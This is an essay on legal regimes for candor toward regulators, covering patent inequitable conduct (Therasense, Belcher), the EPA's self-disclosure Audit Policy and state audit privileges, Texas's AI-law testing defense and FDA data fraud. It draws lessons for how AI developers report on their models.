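The doctrine grew out of three Supreme Court cases. In *Keystone Driller* (1933), a patent owner paid a man who might have used the invention earlier to sign a false affidavit and keep quiet. The owner won its first lawsuit because that defendant never learned of the payment, but the next defendants did. In *Hazel-Atlas* (1944), a company's lawyers wrote an article praising its invention, had a well-known expert sign it, and gave it to the patent office as independent evidence. This was discovered only in a later lawsuit. In *Precision Instrument* (1945), a company discovered that a rival applicant had lied under oath, took over the rival's application in a private settlement, and then tried to enforce the resulting patent.

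The Court held that owners who behaved this way had "unclean hands" and could not ask judges for help. It dismissed their lawsuits but did not cancel their patents. Later courts began to punish silence as well as fabricated evidence, and they made the whole patent unenforceable.

The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals nationwide, then made the offense easier to prove. In some decisions of the 1980s it accepted negligence as evidence of intent to deceive, so an applicant who had only been careless could lose the whole patent. It treated information as material if a reasonable examiner would probably have considered it important. It also adopted a "sliding scale" that let strong proof of materiality make up for weak proof of intent.

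### How often defendants made the charge

Defendants had so much to gain that they often accused patent owners of deceiving the patent office. Judges and officials used figures on how often this happened to justify weakening the rule, but those figures are disputed. In *Therasense*, the court cited an estimate that 80% of infringement cases included the charge. *Recalibrating Our Empirical Understanding of Inequitable Conduct* (Rantanen, 2013) traced the estimate to a 1988 position paper by a committee of patent lawyers, which gave no data.

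The court also cited a 2009 study by Christian Mammen, which reported that the share of patent cases with the charge had risen from 4% in 2000 to 40% in 2008. Mammen had counted court filings in a commercial database and divided the total by the number of new cases. But the database had grown over those years. Rantanen showed that searches for the word "chicken" returned 1,610 filings for 2008, up from 285 for 2000. One case can also produce many filings that repeat the same charge.

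Rantanen instead calculated the share of cases with a filed answer in which an answer contained the words "inequitable conduct". That share rose from 26% in 2000 to 41% in 2008 and then fell to 21% in 2012. Even these figures probably overstate the number of serious accusations, because some defendants listed the phrase among other defenses without alleging any facts.

Courts ruled on few charges of inequitable conduct. Rantanen cites a study of cases from January 2005 to May 2010 in which the charge appeared in 3,033 cases and received a substantive ruling in 200, about one in fifteen. *The Federal Circuit and Inequitable Conduct* (Petherbridge, Rantanen and Mojibi, 2011) covers 361 analyses of the issue on appeal from 1983 to 2010. Patent owners won 76% of the time, according to Patently-O's *The Federal Circuit and Inequitable Conduct Part II* (2010). The Federal Circuit found inequitable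 conduct only about two and a half times a year.

The many accusations and few findings don't show whether defendants were abusing the rule, though critics took them as proof of it. Rantanen points out that patent owners may settle the worst cases before the facts become public. A company that sees its own incriminating emails in discovery has a strong reason to drop its lawsuit, and the deception then never appears in the statistics.

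### Nine hundred references and no guide to them

The penalty also changed what honest applicants did. Listing one more document costs applicants little, but omitting it might lose them the patent. If a patent is worth $50 million and leaving out a marginal article has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying it, the expected loss is $500, which is probably more than the cost of listing the article.

Applicants responded by sending examiners almost everything. In *Therasense*, the US government described an application with 900 references and no indication of which ones mattered most. A biotechnology industry group described another with an 18-page list of references. The government told the court that such submissions made examination less effective and added to the office's backlog.

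*Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?* (Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat, 2010) tested whether examiners used this material. In the files of more than a thousand patents, it compared the references that applicants submitted with those that examiners relied on to reject claims. In the 2010 draft, applicants supplied 74% of all the references cited on the patents but only 13% of those used in rejections, according to Patently-O's *Examiners Ignore Applicant-Submitted Prior Art* (2010). The version published in 2013 reported that examiners left 98% of the US patents that applicants submitted unused, along with about 99% of the submitted material other than patents, according to Nexus Decode.

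Examiners made little use of applicants' references even when the list was short, so the flood of references cannot be the only reason. The study also found that neither late submission nor uniformly weak references explained the result. The explanation favored in the study is that people value what they find themselves more than what others give them. That remains a guess, because the study measured which references examiners cited, not their reasons.

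There are more ordinary explanations. Patently-O notes that years may pass between an application and its examination, so examiners can find newer prior art, and that applicants often rewrite their claims in the meantime, which makes the original references less relevant. Managing IP's *Examiners' union criticises Lemley study* reports the union president's objection that the study should have tested whether the examiners' own references were at least as good as the applicants'. An examiner who finds a stronger document does not need to cite a weaker one from the applicant.

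The study by Cotropia and colleagues shows that an agency can receive a large volume of disclosures and make little use of them. They go too far, however, in suggesting that it may make little sense to punish applicants for withholding prior art, since examiners would not have used it. The study covered documents that applicants chose to submit, whereas the doctrine concerns those they chose to hide, which are likely to be more damaging.

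### Therasense and the narrower duty

*Therasense* concerned test strips that measure sugar in a diabetic's blood. Abbott, the patent owner, applied in 1984, and the patent office repeatedly rejected the application over 13 years, with many of the rejections based on an older Abbott patent. In 1997 Abbott made the new argument that its sensor worked on whole blood without a protective membrane, whereas the older design needed one. But the older patent said the membrane was used "optionally, but preferably" on live blood. Abbott's research director swore that a skilled reader would not take this to mean the membrane was optional, and the office granted the patent.

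A few years earlier, Abbott had told the European Patent Office the opposite. Defending the European version of the older patent, it had called the same sentence "unequivocally clear" and said the membrane was optional. It did not show the American examiner those European briefs. When Abbott sued its competitors, the trial judge held the patent unenforceable.

All eleven active judges of the Federal Circuit heard the appeal in order to rewrite the doctrine. Six joined the main opinion in full, and four dissented on what should count as material. The table shows the positions on an applicant who withholds information.

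| | Looser decisions of the 1980s | Majority in 2011 | Dissent in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Negligence could be enough | Specific intent to deceive | Specific intent to deceive |
| Material information | What a reasonable examiner would probably consider important | What would have led the office to refuse a claim | What Rule 56 covers, including facts that contradict the applicant's position |
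| Sliding scale between the two | Yes | No | No |

To prove intent, a competitor must now show by clear and convincing evidence that the applicant knew of the information, knew that it was material, and deliberately withheld it. Courts may infer intent from circumstantial evidence, but only if deceit is "the single most reasonable inference", so the patent survives if an innocent explanation is equally reasonable.

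Under the majority's "but-for" test, a deception is material if the office would have refused at least one claim had it not been deceived. Proof of this needs only to show that it is more likely than not. The majority made an exception for "affirmative egregious misconduct", such as filing an unmistakably false affidavit, but never for silence. Such misconduct counts as material whether or not it affected the outcome.

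Under the ruling, Rule 56 still requires applicants to disclose facts that contradict their arguments. But an applicant who hides such a fact loses the patent only if the fact would have been decisive.

#### The argument over but-for materiality

Judge William Bryson, dissenting in the Federal Circuit's *Therasense v. Becton*, argued that this left applicants little reason to be candid. Suppose an earlier sale of a product would defeat a patent worth $100 million, and there is a 20% chance that a competitor would discover the sale. An applicant who discloses the sale gets nothing, while one who hides it has an 80% chance of keeping the patent, for an average gain of $80 million. An applicant who is caught loses only a patent that it should never have had. As the deterrence formula implies, taking back the gain without a further penalty cannot deter lying when some liars escape.

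The majority replied that an applicant gains no advantage from deception if the office would have granted the patent anyway. But an applicant deciding what to hide does not yet know which information would change the office's decision, and hiding it keeps the examiner from judging whether it matters. Forfeiture is the most severe when the patent was otherwise sound, and the majority's test rules out forfeiture in most of those cases.

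Bryson's argument has a limit, because the penalty still falls on the whole patent. An applicant who hides a document that would defeat only one claim out of ten risks losing the other nine, which they would have kept by disclosing it. Possible legal fees and antitrust damages add to that risk. The deterrent is weakest when the hidden fact would defeat the entire patent, which is also when an applicant has the most to gain by hiding it.

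The two sides also disagreed about whether the stricter intent rule alone would stop applicants from submitting too many references. The patent office told the court that it would. The majority answered that the court had already tried a stricter rule in a 1988 decision, *Kingsdown*, which rejected even gross negligence as proof of intent, and that neither the accusations nor the excessive disclosure had declined. Bryson noted, however, that some later decisions had departed from *Kingsdown*, so the stricter rule had never been applied consistently.

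Bryson also explained why the office couldn't enforce candor itself. The office lacks investigators and rarely has access to the relevant facts. It must also bring disciplinary charges within five years, but seldom learns of deception that soon.

Judge Kathleen O'Malley, who agreed with the majority on intent, proposed changing the penalty instead. She would have let trial judges cancel some of the patent's claims, dismiss the lawsuit or devise another remedy in proportion to the offense. She argued that a flexible penalty would give defendants less reason to make weak accusations. It would also have put less pressure on applicants to submit everything, but the penalty would have been harder to predict.

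### What happened after 2011

Under the new standard, the trial court again found inequitable conduct in Abbott's case in 2012, according to *Unenforceable Patents* (Rantanen, 2012). But other patent owners avoided such a finding because intent was not proved. The law firm Finnegan (2013) describes a case involving Boston Scientific in which a patent attorney had seen a material document and failed to submit it, but testified to having no memory of reviewing it. The trial court found no intent to deceive. The Federal Circuit noted substantial evidence against the attorney's truthfulness but upheld the finding because the trial judge had heard the attorney testify.

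Accusations fell, but *Therasense* can explain only part of the drop. In Rantanen's figures, the decline began in 2009, two years before the ruling. That year the Federal Circuit decided *Exergen*, which required defendants to state who had deceived the office, about what, when, where and how. Rantanen also warns that the rise and fall may be random, because there is no statistically significant trend over the whole period from 2000 to 2012.

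Swanson, in *The Exergen and Therasense effects*, concluded from a separate set of data that *Exergen* was probably enough to suppress weak accusations, and that *Therasense* made real deception too hard to prove. Swanson would restore the Rule 56 test, while Johnson (2017), in *The Case for Eliminating Patent Law's Inequitable Conduct Defense*, would abolish the doctrine. The timing of the decline supports Swanson's view. Requiring accusers to give details discourages empty charges, while but-for materiality also protects applicants who did deceive the office.

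Much now depends on evidence of what people knew. *The Return of the Plague*, by Avery, Kempf and Liang, explains that in *Regeneron v. Merus* (2017) a divided Federal Circuit upheld a finding of inequitable conduct that the trial judge had inferred from the patent owner's misconduct during the lawsuit. A company that hides its records in court may therefore lose the benefit of the doubt about what it told the patent office.

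In *Freshub v. Amazon* (2024), the owner of a voice-shopping patent had abandoned an application and revived it five years later with a statement that the abandonment was unintentional. The parties agreed that the statement was material. Amazon still lost on this issue because it lacked clear and convincing evidence that the statement was false, according to the law firm Harness IP.

### Belcher: one acidity range, two agencies

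The Federal Circuit's decision in *Belcher Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. Hospira, Inc.* (2021) illustrates the whole process. Belcher wanted to sell an injectable form of epinephrine (adrenaline) and needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Epinephrine in solution slowly turns into a weaker mirror-image form, at a rate that depends on the solution's acidity, or pH.

Belcher's 2012 application to the FDA relied on data from an existing product from the Swiss company Sintetica. Belcher proposed to manufacture its version at a pH of 2.4 to 2.6 and called Sintetica's range, 2.8 to 3.3, the "old" one. In October 2013 the FDA asked how the new range would affect the drug's conversion into the weaker form. Belcher's consultants warned that departing from the old range would delay approval, so the company went back to it. The FDA approved the drug in July 2015.

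Belcher's chief executive had applied in August 2014 for a patent on an epinephrine solution with a pH of 2.8 to 3.3. The examiner rejected it as obvious because an earlier Canadian application covered a broader range, from 2.2 to 5.0. In November 2015, just over three months after the FDA's approval, the applicant's lawyer replied that the narrower range had "unexpectedly" proved critical to keeping the drug potent. The examiner accepted this and granted the patent, writing that nothing in the prior art suggested the range would have this effect.

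Darren Rubin, Belcher's chief science officer, had worked on both applications and had information about three things that undermined the argument, but the examiner received none of it. The first was Sintetica's product. The second was a scientific article about a similar pH range, which Belcher had cited to the FDA twice. The third was a product that a company called JHP already sold in the US. Belcher had bought three batches and had them tested, finding pH values of 2.9, 2.9 and 3.1.

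In 2017 Belcher sued Hospira, which wanted to sell its own epinephrine injection. At the trial in 2019, Hospira's lawyers compared the drug file with the patent file. Rubin testified that he had thought the other products were irrelevant because they contained more epinephrine than their labels stated, to allow for losses. The judge found this implausible and concluded that intent to deceive was the only reasonable inference. The Federal Circuit agreed in September 2021, nearly six years after the misleading reply to the examiner.

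Belcher told the FDA that the range was old, because a familiar process would win approval sooner, but told the patent office that the range was a discovery, because only a discovery could earn a patent. The contradiction was much stronger evidence than either statement alone because it showed that Belcher knew the facts it withheld.

*Belcher* also supports part of Bryson's criticism. The trial court separately found that the claims Belcher asserted against Hospira were obvious in light of JHP's product, and Belcher did not appeal that finding. Those claims would therefore have failed even if no one had proved deception.

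The decision drew attention in Congress, where Senators Patrick Leahy and Thom Tillis asked the patent office to act against conflicting statements to federal agencies, according to Cooley's *Inconsistent Positions at FDA and USPTO Render Patent Unenforceable* (2021). The FDA and the patent office had each held half of the evidence since 2015, but the two halves were not brought together until a competitor's lawsuit.

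### Correcting the record and charging for volume

In 2011 Congress tried to make it easier for patent owners to correct past omissions and errors by creating supplemental examination. The owner submits the missing or corrected information to the patent office, which decides within three months whether it raises a substantial new question about the patent. If it does, the office re-examines the patent and may cancel or narrow its claims. In return for the disclosure, courts may not hold the patent unenforceable because of the earlier omission or error.

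This protection has conditions like those of a good leniency program. The owner must finish the process before suing anyone over the patent, and it gets no protection if a competitor has already made a detailed accusation in court, so it has to confess before an opponent has built a case. If the office finds signs of a material fraud, it must refer the matter to the Attorney General.

However, the offer has limited appeal for many owners. If the hidden information would defeat the whole patent, confessing leads to the loss the owner was trying to avoid. If the information would have made no difference, *Therasense* already protects an owner who merely kept silent. The procedure is most useful to an owner who has filed a false affidavit or wants to give up one bad claim to save the others. Owners do not have to use it, and those who never plan to sue have little reason to.

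The flood of references continued after *Therasense*. In January 2025 the patent office began charging for large submissions: $200 once an applicant has listed more than 50 items, rising to a total of $500 above 100 items and $800 above 200. The application with 900 references would cost less than a dollar per reference. The fee may discourage some careless copying of lists, but it is tiny compared with the value of a patent that an omission might destroy. It is also based on the number of items and doesn't require the applicant to say which documents matter.

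### What carries over to reports on AI models

Patent law produces well-informed accusers without paying them. Hospira had a product to sell, the money to investigate, and a court order giving it access to Belcher's files. A false report about an AI model creates no such opponent. Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and a competing developer gains no rights by proving that a rival misreported a test. Whether an AI developer holds anything comparable to a patent that it could forfeit is a separate question.

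Even in patent law, this kind of detection is slow and selective. Competitors investigate only patents that someone tries to enforce, so deception in the others can go unnoticed. A six-year delay may be tolerable when the harm is an undeserved monopoly, but by then a developer may have replaced an AI model several times, and any harm from a hidden danger may already have happened. Detection also requires old records to survive. Hospira's case relied on emails and test results from 2013, six years before the trial. SB 53's five-year retention rule, however, covers only the unredacted versions of published documents, not internal test records.

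The central issue in both *Therasense* and *Belcher* was that a company had given different accounts to different authorities. AI developers have similar reasons to vary their accounts. A developer may want customers to believe that its model has expert knowledge of biology and regulators to believe that it would be of little help to someone making a virus. Both claims might be true, but a regulator that compares them will know what to ask about, and it can compare them without access to the model.

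The choice of materiality test may matter most for omissions. SB 53 does not define "materially," and a court interpreting the word could not easily borrow the but-for test. That test depends on whether the truth would have changed a decision, and the California office that receives the reports does not approve or reject models. The looser "reasonable examiner" test would fit, but combined with a heavy penalty it could encourage developers to overwhelm the office with test logs.

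The part of Rule 56 that covers facts contradicting the applicant's position is better suited to AI reports. A developer that claimed its model could not help with a virus would have to disclose the one test in twelve that suggested otherwise, but not every routine log. The *Therasense* majority thought this part of the rule too broad, because almost anything might bear on a general claim that an invention is not obvious. A general claim that a model is "safe" would cause the same problem. The rule works better when the developer has to make specific claims, such as that a novice using the model failed at a named laboratory task.

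## Penalty relief and privilege for environmental audits

Patent law penalizes applicants who hide information. Since the 1990s, American environmental regulators have tried supplementing penalties with rewards for companies that look for their own violations and admit them. Companies usually look for violations through an environmental audit, a systematic review of whether a factory or other site complies with the rules.

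An audit report helps managers, but it also lists offenses that a prosecutor could use against the company. Coors became the standard example of this risk in the early 1990s. The brewer voluntarily studied the vapors escaping from its Colorado brewery, found far more pollution than anyone had assumed, and told the state. Colorado penalized it more than $1 million, though the state later reduced the amount. Industry groups concluded that companies were safer not investigating their own pollution.

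### Reduction, immunity and privilege

Lawmakers have offered companies three kinds of protection, which people often confuse. A factory's audit might find, for example, that someone switched off a filter for three months.

- With a **penalty reduction**, the factory tells the agency what happened and pays less than it otherwise would. The agency keeps the power to refuse the discount if the facts are bad enough.
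- With **immunity**, the factory also tells the agency, but a statute bars the penalty altogether if the factory meets the law's conditions.
- With **audit privilege**, the factory can keep the audit report out of court and away from investigators. An inspector may still examine the filter, but can't read the document that explains how long it was off and who knew.

A regulator that offers reduced penalties or immunity gives up money in exchange for information. A privilege lets companies withhold audit findings from the regulator, in the hope that they will look harder for problems and fix the ones they find.

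The federal government chose to reduce penalties. Oregon passed the first state environmental audit privilege law in 1993, and more than twenty states followed with privilege, immunity or both.

### The federal offer and its nine conditions

The EPA announced its Audit Policy in December 1995, in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995). The version now in force, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), kept the structure but extended the disclosure deadline from 10 days to 21.

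The policy divides a civil penalty into two parts. The economic benefit is what the company gained by not complying, such as the money it saved by postponing new equipment. The gravity-based part is everything above that, and reflects how bad the conduct was. A company that meets all nine conditions pays no gravity-based penalty:

1. It found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system.
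2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that a law, permit or settlement required.
3. It told the EPA in writing within 21 days, or sooner if another law says so.
4. It acted before the government or an outside party was likely to expose the problem.
5. It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
6. It agreed to take steps to prevent a recurrence.
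7. It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement.
9. It cooperated, and did not hide or destroy evidence.

A company that meets every condition except the first still gets 75% off the gravity-based part of the penalty. The EPA will also generally not recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the last eight, if it acted in good faith. This does not protect individual employees, or companies whose officials knowingly took part in the violation. The Department of Justice makes the final decision on prosecution and can ignore the EPA's recommendation.

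The 21 days begin when any officer, director, employee or agent of the site has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has occurred or may have occurred. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by keeping the news from its lawyers. The EPA advises companies that are unsure to disclose and let the agency decide. The Illinois AI law uses a similar trigger for incident reports.

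Condition 4 rules out confessions that come too late to be useful. A company loses the discount if, before it confesses, an employee has reported the violation to the government, a citizens' group has given notice of a lawsuit, or an inspection of the site has begun. The policy makes some allowance for a company that confesses in good faith without knowing that a civil investigation is under way.

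Condition 2 would cause difficulty if a legislature copied it into AI law. Under this condition, a company gets no discount for a violation that its legally required emissions monitor detected, since it had no choice about looking. If a statute required AI developers to run a particular dangerous capability evaluation, the copied rule would deny leniency for anything that evaluation revealed. The condition concerns only how the company found the violation, so a company that found one voluntarily can still earn the discount even if a separate law required it to report.

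#### What disclosure costs

Imagine a plant that saved $200,000 by postponing a pollution control. The EPA would ordinarily add a gravity-based penalty of $800,000.

| What the company does | Economic benefit | Gravity-based part | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all nine conditions | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Meets all except systematic discovery | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Discloses too late, and gets no credit for good faith | $200,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
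| Stays silent until an inspector finds the violation | $200,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |

A company that discloses a violation gets an 80% discount on the penalty but must also install the control. If the full penalty is $1 million and the control costs $300,000, disclosure costs $500,000. Silence costs $1.3 million if an inspector finds the violation and nothing otherwise, so a company that cares only about money will disclose only if it thinks the chance of detection is above about 38%. If it did not find the violation through systematic discovery, the threshold rises to about 54%.

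The same calculation favors disclosure much more when the violation is a missing form. Suppose the gravity-based penalty would be $50,000 and filing the form costs $500 of staff time. The EPA may waive the penalty for an insignificant economic benefit, in which case disclosure costs only the $500, and the company gains by disclosing if the chance of detection is above 1%. A policy with these terms should therefore attract many disclosures about paperwork and few about expensive equipment, unless inspectors are likely to find the equipment violation anyway.

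### Confession by web form

By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities under the policy, according to the EPA. In the agency's survey of users, 88% said they would use it again. The survey measured satisfaction among companies that had received penalty relief, so it can't show whether the policy uncovered violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

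EPA eventually received so many disclosures that it struggled to answer them. In December 2015, its *Notice of eDisclosure Portal Launch* (2015) introduced a website that processes most civil disclosures automatically and sorts them into two categories.

Category 1 covers routine failures to file reports under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to tell local communities about the hazardous chemicals they store and release. If the company certifies that it meets every condition, the system issues a notice closing the matter without a penalty. The notice holds only if the disclosure was accurate and complete, so a company that leaves something out may lose this protection.

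Category 2 covers nearly everything else, including potentially dangerous releases. For these disclosures, the system sends only an acknowledgment. The EPA decides whether the company qualifies for a penalty reduction if and when it considers enforcement, which it may never do. This saves staff time but weakens the incentive to disclose, because the company admits a violation without learning what it will pay.

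#### What the inspector general found

The EPA had promised to screen Category 2 disclosures for crimes and imminent hazards. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure* (2022) found that five of the agency's ten regional offices did not screen them. One office said it lacked the staff, and another had no access to the system. Two more believed headquarters was doing the screening, while headquarters said the regions were responsible.

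The inspectors also could not reliably tell which companies had reported violations more than once, because the database did not clearly separate one submission from another. That made the rule against repeat violations hard to enforce. The agency had no measure of whether the system improved compliance.

From 1995 through 2020, companies disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities, and the EPA refused a penalty discount because of a significant concern fewer than 12 times. One of those cases involved a hazardous release that forced the surrounding community to evacuate. The low number may mean that companies seldom disclose dangerous violations this way. The agency told the EPA Office of Inspector General that other laws require companies to report spills immediately, so they would be unlikely to use the disclosure website for them. But the EPA would also refuse very few discounts if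 it didn't read the disclosures, and the count alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

The EPA accepted all four of the inspectors' recommendations. It agreed to train its staff by September 2022 and write national screening guidance and performance measures by September 2023.

### What companies chose to disclose

In 2004, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations more often involved failures to report or keep records, and less often emissions. The EPA Office of Inspector General also found that more than half of the violations companies disclosed through 2020 were reporting failures under the community right-to-know law.

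The comparison can't show that companies confessed to small offenses and hid large ones, because it includes only violations that someone disclosed or detected. The policy's conditions also exclude many serious cases. A factory usually learns that it has exceeded a pollution limit from monitoring that its permit requires, so the violation fails condition 2. A violation that caused serious harm fails condition 8. Some companies may also have repaired large problems without telling anyone. The study does undermine the EPA's use of the number of disclosures as proof of success.

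Law firms openly advise companies to be selective about what they disclose. In *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, D'Angelo and Green (2025) advise companies to be "strategic" about which problems to disclose and which to correct only going forward. They also suggest having lawyers direct the audit so that attorney-client privilege protects its findings. Because this is ordinary legal advice, a regulator shouldn't treat a company's disclosures as a fair sample of what its audits found.

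### Inspections and the decision to confess

In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) studied what leads facilities to disclose violations under the Audit Policy by matching disclosures to each facility's enforcement history. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity for the violations they disclosed.

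Stafford's 2007 study found a similar pattern among facilities that handle hazardous waste. Those inspected often were more likely to disclose than those unlikely to be inspected. Both results match the theory of leniency, in which a reduced penalty persuades companies to disclose only if they expect to be caught.

Neither study is an experiment, however, so some of the link between inspections and disclosure could exist even if inspections persuaded no one to disclose. Regulators inspect troubled sites more often, and those sites have more violations to disclose. The studies could also underestimate the effect of inspections, because companies cannot self-disclose a violation that an inspector has already found.

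Stafford also found that facilities that disclosed violations were rewarded with a lower probability of inspection afterward, and that this benefit was larger for those with poor compliance records. A company could exploit this by disclosing only some of its violations. The data are consistent with this strategy but don't show why any company disclosed.

#### Did the disclosers improve?

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared facilities that disclosed violations with others that did not. They too found that regulators shifted inspections away from the disclosers. The disclosers went on to improve both their legal compliance and their environmental performance, which suggests that many deserved fewer inspections.

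The finding on environmental performance matters because the compliance record alone would be ambiguous. If inspectors visit a site less often, they will record fewer violations there even if compliance has not changed. Performance data avoid that problem, although companies report much of their own pollution data.

A harder problem is that companies choose whether to disclose. A new plant manager might start an audit, disclose violations to the EPA and replace old equipment in the same year. Disclosure and improvement would then occur together without one causing the other. Comparing similar facilities reduces this problem only for differences recorded in the data, which don't include a manager's intentions. Whether disclosure causes improvement matters a great deal to a legislature that hopes a leniency program will change how companies behave. It may not matter much to a regulator deciding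 where to send inspectors, because disclosure can be a useful sign of a well-run site without being the cause.

Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) gives a reason for caution about relaxing oversight too far. It examined which industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

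### The dispute over audit privilege

The EPA opposed state privilege laws from the start. Its main objection was that a privilege hides facts as well as opinions. An audit report may be the best record of what caused a violation, how far the pollution spread and how to prevent another violation. Many of the bills then before legislatures would arguably have covered health studies and measurements of contaminated sediment. The agency feared that defendants would label almost any damaging document an "audit", and that courts would have to hold a private hearing over each one.

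The agency also argued that companies didn't need the protection. Since 1986 it had refrained from routinely requesting audit reports, though it would seek them when it had independent evidence of a violation. Auditing had spread rapidly without the protection. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, the few large and mid-sized companies that did not audit ranked confidentiality among their least important reasons for not doing so. More than half of the respondents said they would audit more in exchange for lower penalties, which the federal policy offered.

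By 2000 the EPA was also criticizing immunity, which it said stopped states from imposing penalties that fit the offense. This objection gave it some influence over state legislatures, because many states enforce federal environmental law on the EPA's behalf and must keep adequate enforcement powers to do so. The agency also reserved the right to bring its own cases. By then, federal courts had unanimously refused to recognize an environmental audit privilege in government investigations.

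Defenders of privilege reply that the EPA can make promises only for itself. The Audit Policy guides the agency's settlements and does not bind the Justice Department, a local prosecutor, or neighbors who sue over polluted water. Disclosure may even help those neighbors, since the EPA publishes the compliance agreements it reaches under the policy. A discount on government fines therefore does little for a company that fears private lawsuits more.

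They add that a well-drafted privilege is narrower than its critics suggest. Oregon's law withdraws the protection if a company claims it for a fraudulent purpose or fails to promptly address a violation the audit found. The government can also keep access to data that another law requires a company to collect.

The reply about private lawsuits is the stronger of the two, because the federal policy does not address such suits. The exceptions are less reassuring. To invoke the exception for uncorrected violations, an agency must show that the report reveals one, and it will have trouble doing so if it can't see the report.

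#### Evidence on the state laws

Supporters of state audit laws promised that they would increase auditing. In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures evaluated state audit laws and policies, partly by surveying manufacturing facilities in states with and without them. It found no sign that the laws had increased auditing. The survey came only a few years after most of the laws passed, and it relied on companies' own accounts, so it could have missed a slow or small effect.

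Even when companies audit, their compliance may not improve for long. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011), in *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?*, studied manufacturing facilities in Michigan and found that auditing had no significant long-run effect on compliance with hazardous waste rules. This doesn't contradict Toffel and Short, because they studied facilities that disclosed violations to a regulator, and a facility can audit itself without disclosing anything. But it weakens the case for a privilege, under which regulators lose access to information in return for audits alone.

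Short and Toffel found that facilities with immunity disclosed more, a result more favorable to the states. But states chose whether to pass immunity laws, and those that did may have differed in other ways that affected disclosure. The increase also doesn't show that the disclosed violations were important, or that the added information was worth the lost penalties.

### Fewer threats, more invitations

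The nine conditions remain in place, but the enforcement around them has changed. In December 2025, Pritzlaff, then the EPA's acting head of enforcement, instructed civil enforcement staff to seek compliance by the quickest and cheapest means and to promote voluntary audits and self-reporting under the slogan "find and fix" (*Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, 2025). Any finding of a violation must now be "clear and unambiguous", and staff must refer disputed interpretations of the law to their superiors for a decision.

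The memo also withdrew 2021 guidance that had encouraged staff to include outside audits, advanced monitoring and wider public reporting in settlements. Staff now need approval from the head of enforcement before negotiating for a third-party audit. The agency is thus inviting companies to report more about themselves while making less use of outside audits, which are one way to check those reports.

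D'Angelo and Green, writing a few months before the memo, expected a gentler approach to make companies more candid. They say that under earlier administrations with a similar outlook, the lower risk of heavy-handed enforcement made many companies more willing to examine their operations and disclose what they found. Crowell & Moring's *Aligning With EPA's Compliance First Enforcement Policy* reports that some analysts instead worry about reduced accountability for violations.

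The studies support the worried analysts more than the lawyers. Facilities reported their own violations more often after enforcement and under frequent inspection, so a policy that reduced both would probably reduce such reports too. The lawyers' claim is based on their experience with clients and may be accurate for companies already inclined to audit. Much also depends on how staff apply Pritzlaff's memo, which still allows immediate formal enforcement against serious, blatant, or knowing and repeated violations, and against companies that refuse reasonable requests for records.

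### Texas's defense for AI companies that test

Texas has brought a version of immunity into AI law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act became law in June 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, it forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. Penalties are up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

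A defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes that a violation has occurred;
- through testing, including adversarial testing or red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave;
- by following guidelines from state agencies;
- through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with the generative AI profile of the federal risk management framework or with another recognized framework.

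A company can qualify for the defense through testing, without complying with any framework, and the clause doesn't say how thorough the testing must be. The clause also lacks most of the conditions that the EPA sets for just reducing a penalty. The company need not tell the state what it found, and there is no deadline for correcting the problem. The clause makes no exception for serious harm or repeat violations, and it doesn't expressly require the company to find the problem before the Attorney General does.

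A separate provision requires the Attorney General to give a company notice and 60 days to cure a violation before suing. To use this cure period, the company must state in writing that it has fixed the problem, supply supporting documents and change its internal policies to prevent a recurrence. The EPA also requires correction, but this process starts when the state alleges a violation rather than when the company discloses one.

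The defense removes one reason not to test, the risk that a bad result might become evidence of an offense. But it may have little practical effect, because the main prohibitions depend on intent, and a company that set out to build a harmful system doesn't need a test to know that it did. The defense would matter more where one team acted with a forbidden purpose and another team's tests exposed it. Even then, the company wouldn't need to raise the defense until the Attorney General accused it, so the state would see the test results only in cases it had already found some other way.

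## How the US drug regulator deals with false data

While the environmental programs try to make it easier for companies to be honest, the FDA, the US drug regulator, relies more on penalizing dishonesty, which it can often do without going to court. No company may sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, and the agency can stop reviewing a company's applications when it no longer trusts the data in them.

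### The generic drug scandal

To sell a generic (a copy of a brand-name drug), a company must show that the copy delivers the same amount of the active ingredient to the bloodstream at about the same rate, and that it stays potent until its expiry date. The company runs or commissions these tests itself. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) quotes Gary Buehler, who headed the FDA's generic drug office for ten years, as saying that without ethical applicants "the whole house of cards will fall down."

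False results can be valuable because they save time. The first generic company to successfully challenge a brand-name patent gets six months without competition from other generics and can charge up to 80% of the brand-name price. Once other companies enter the market, the price falls to about 5%.

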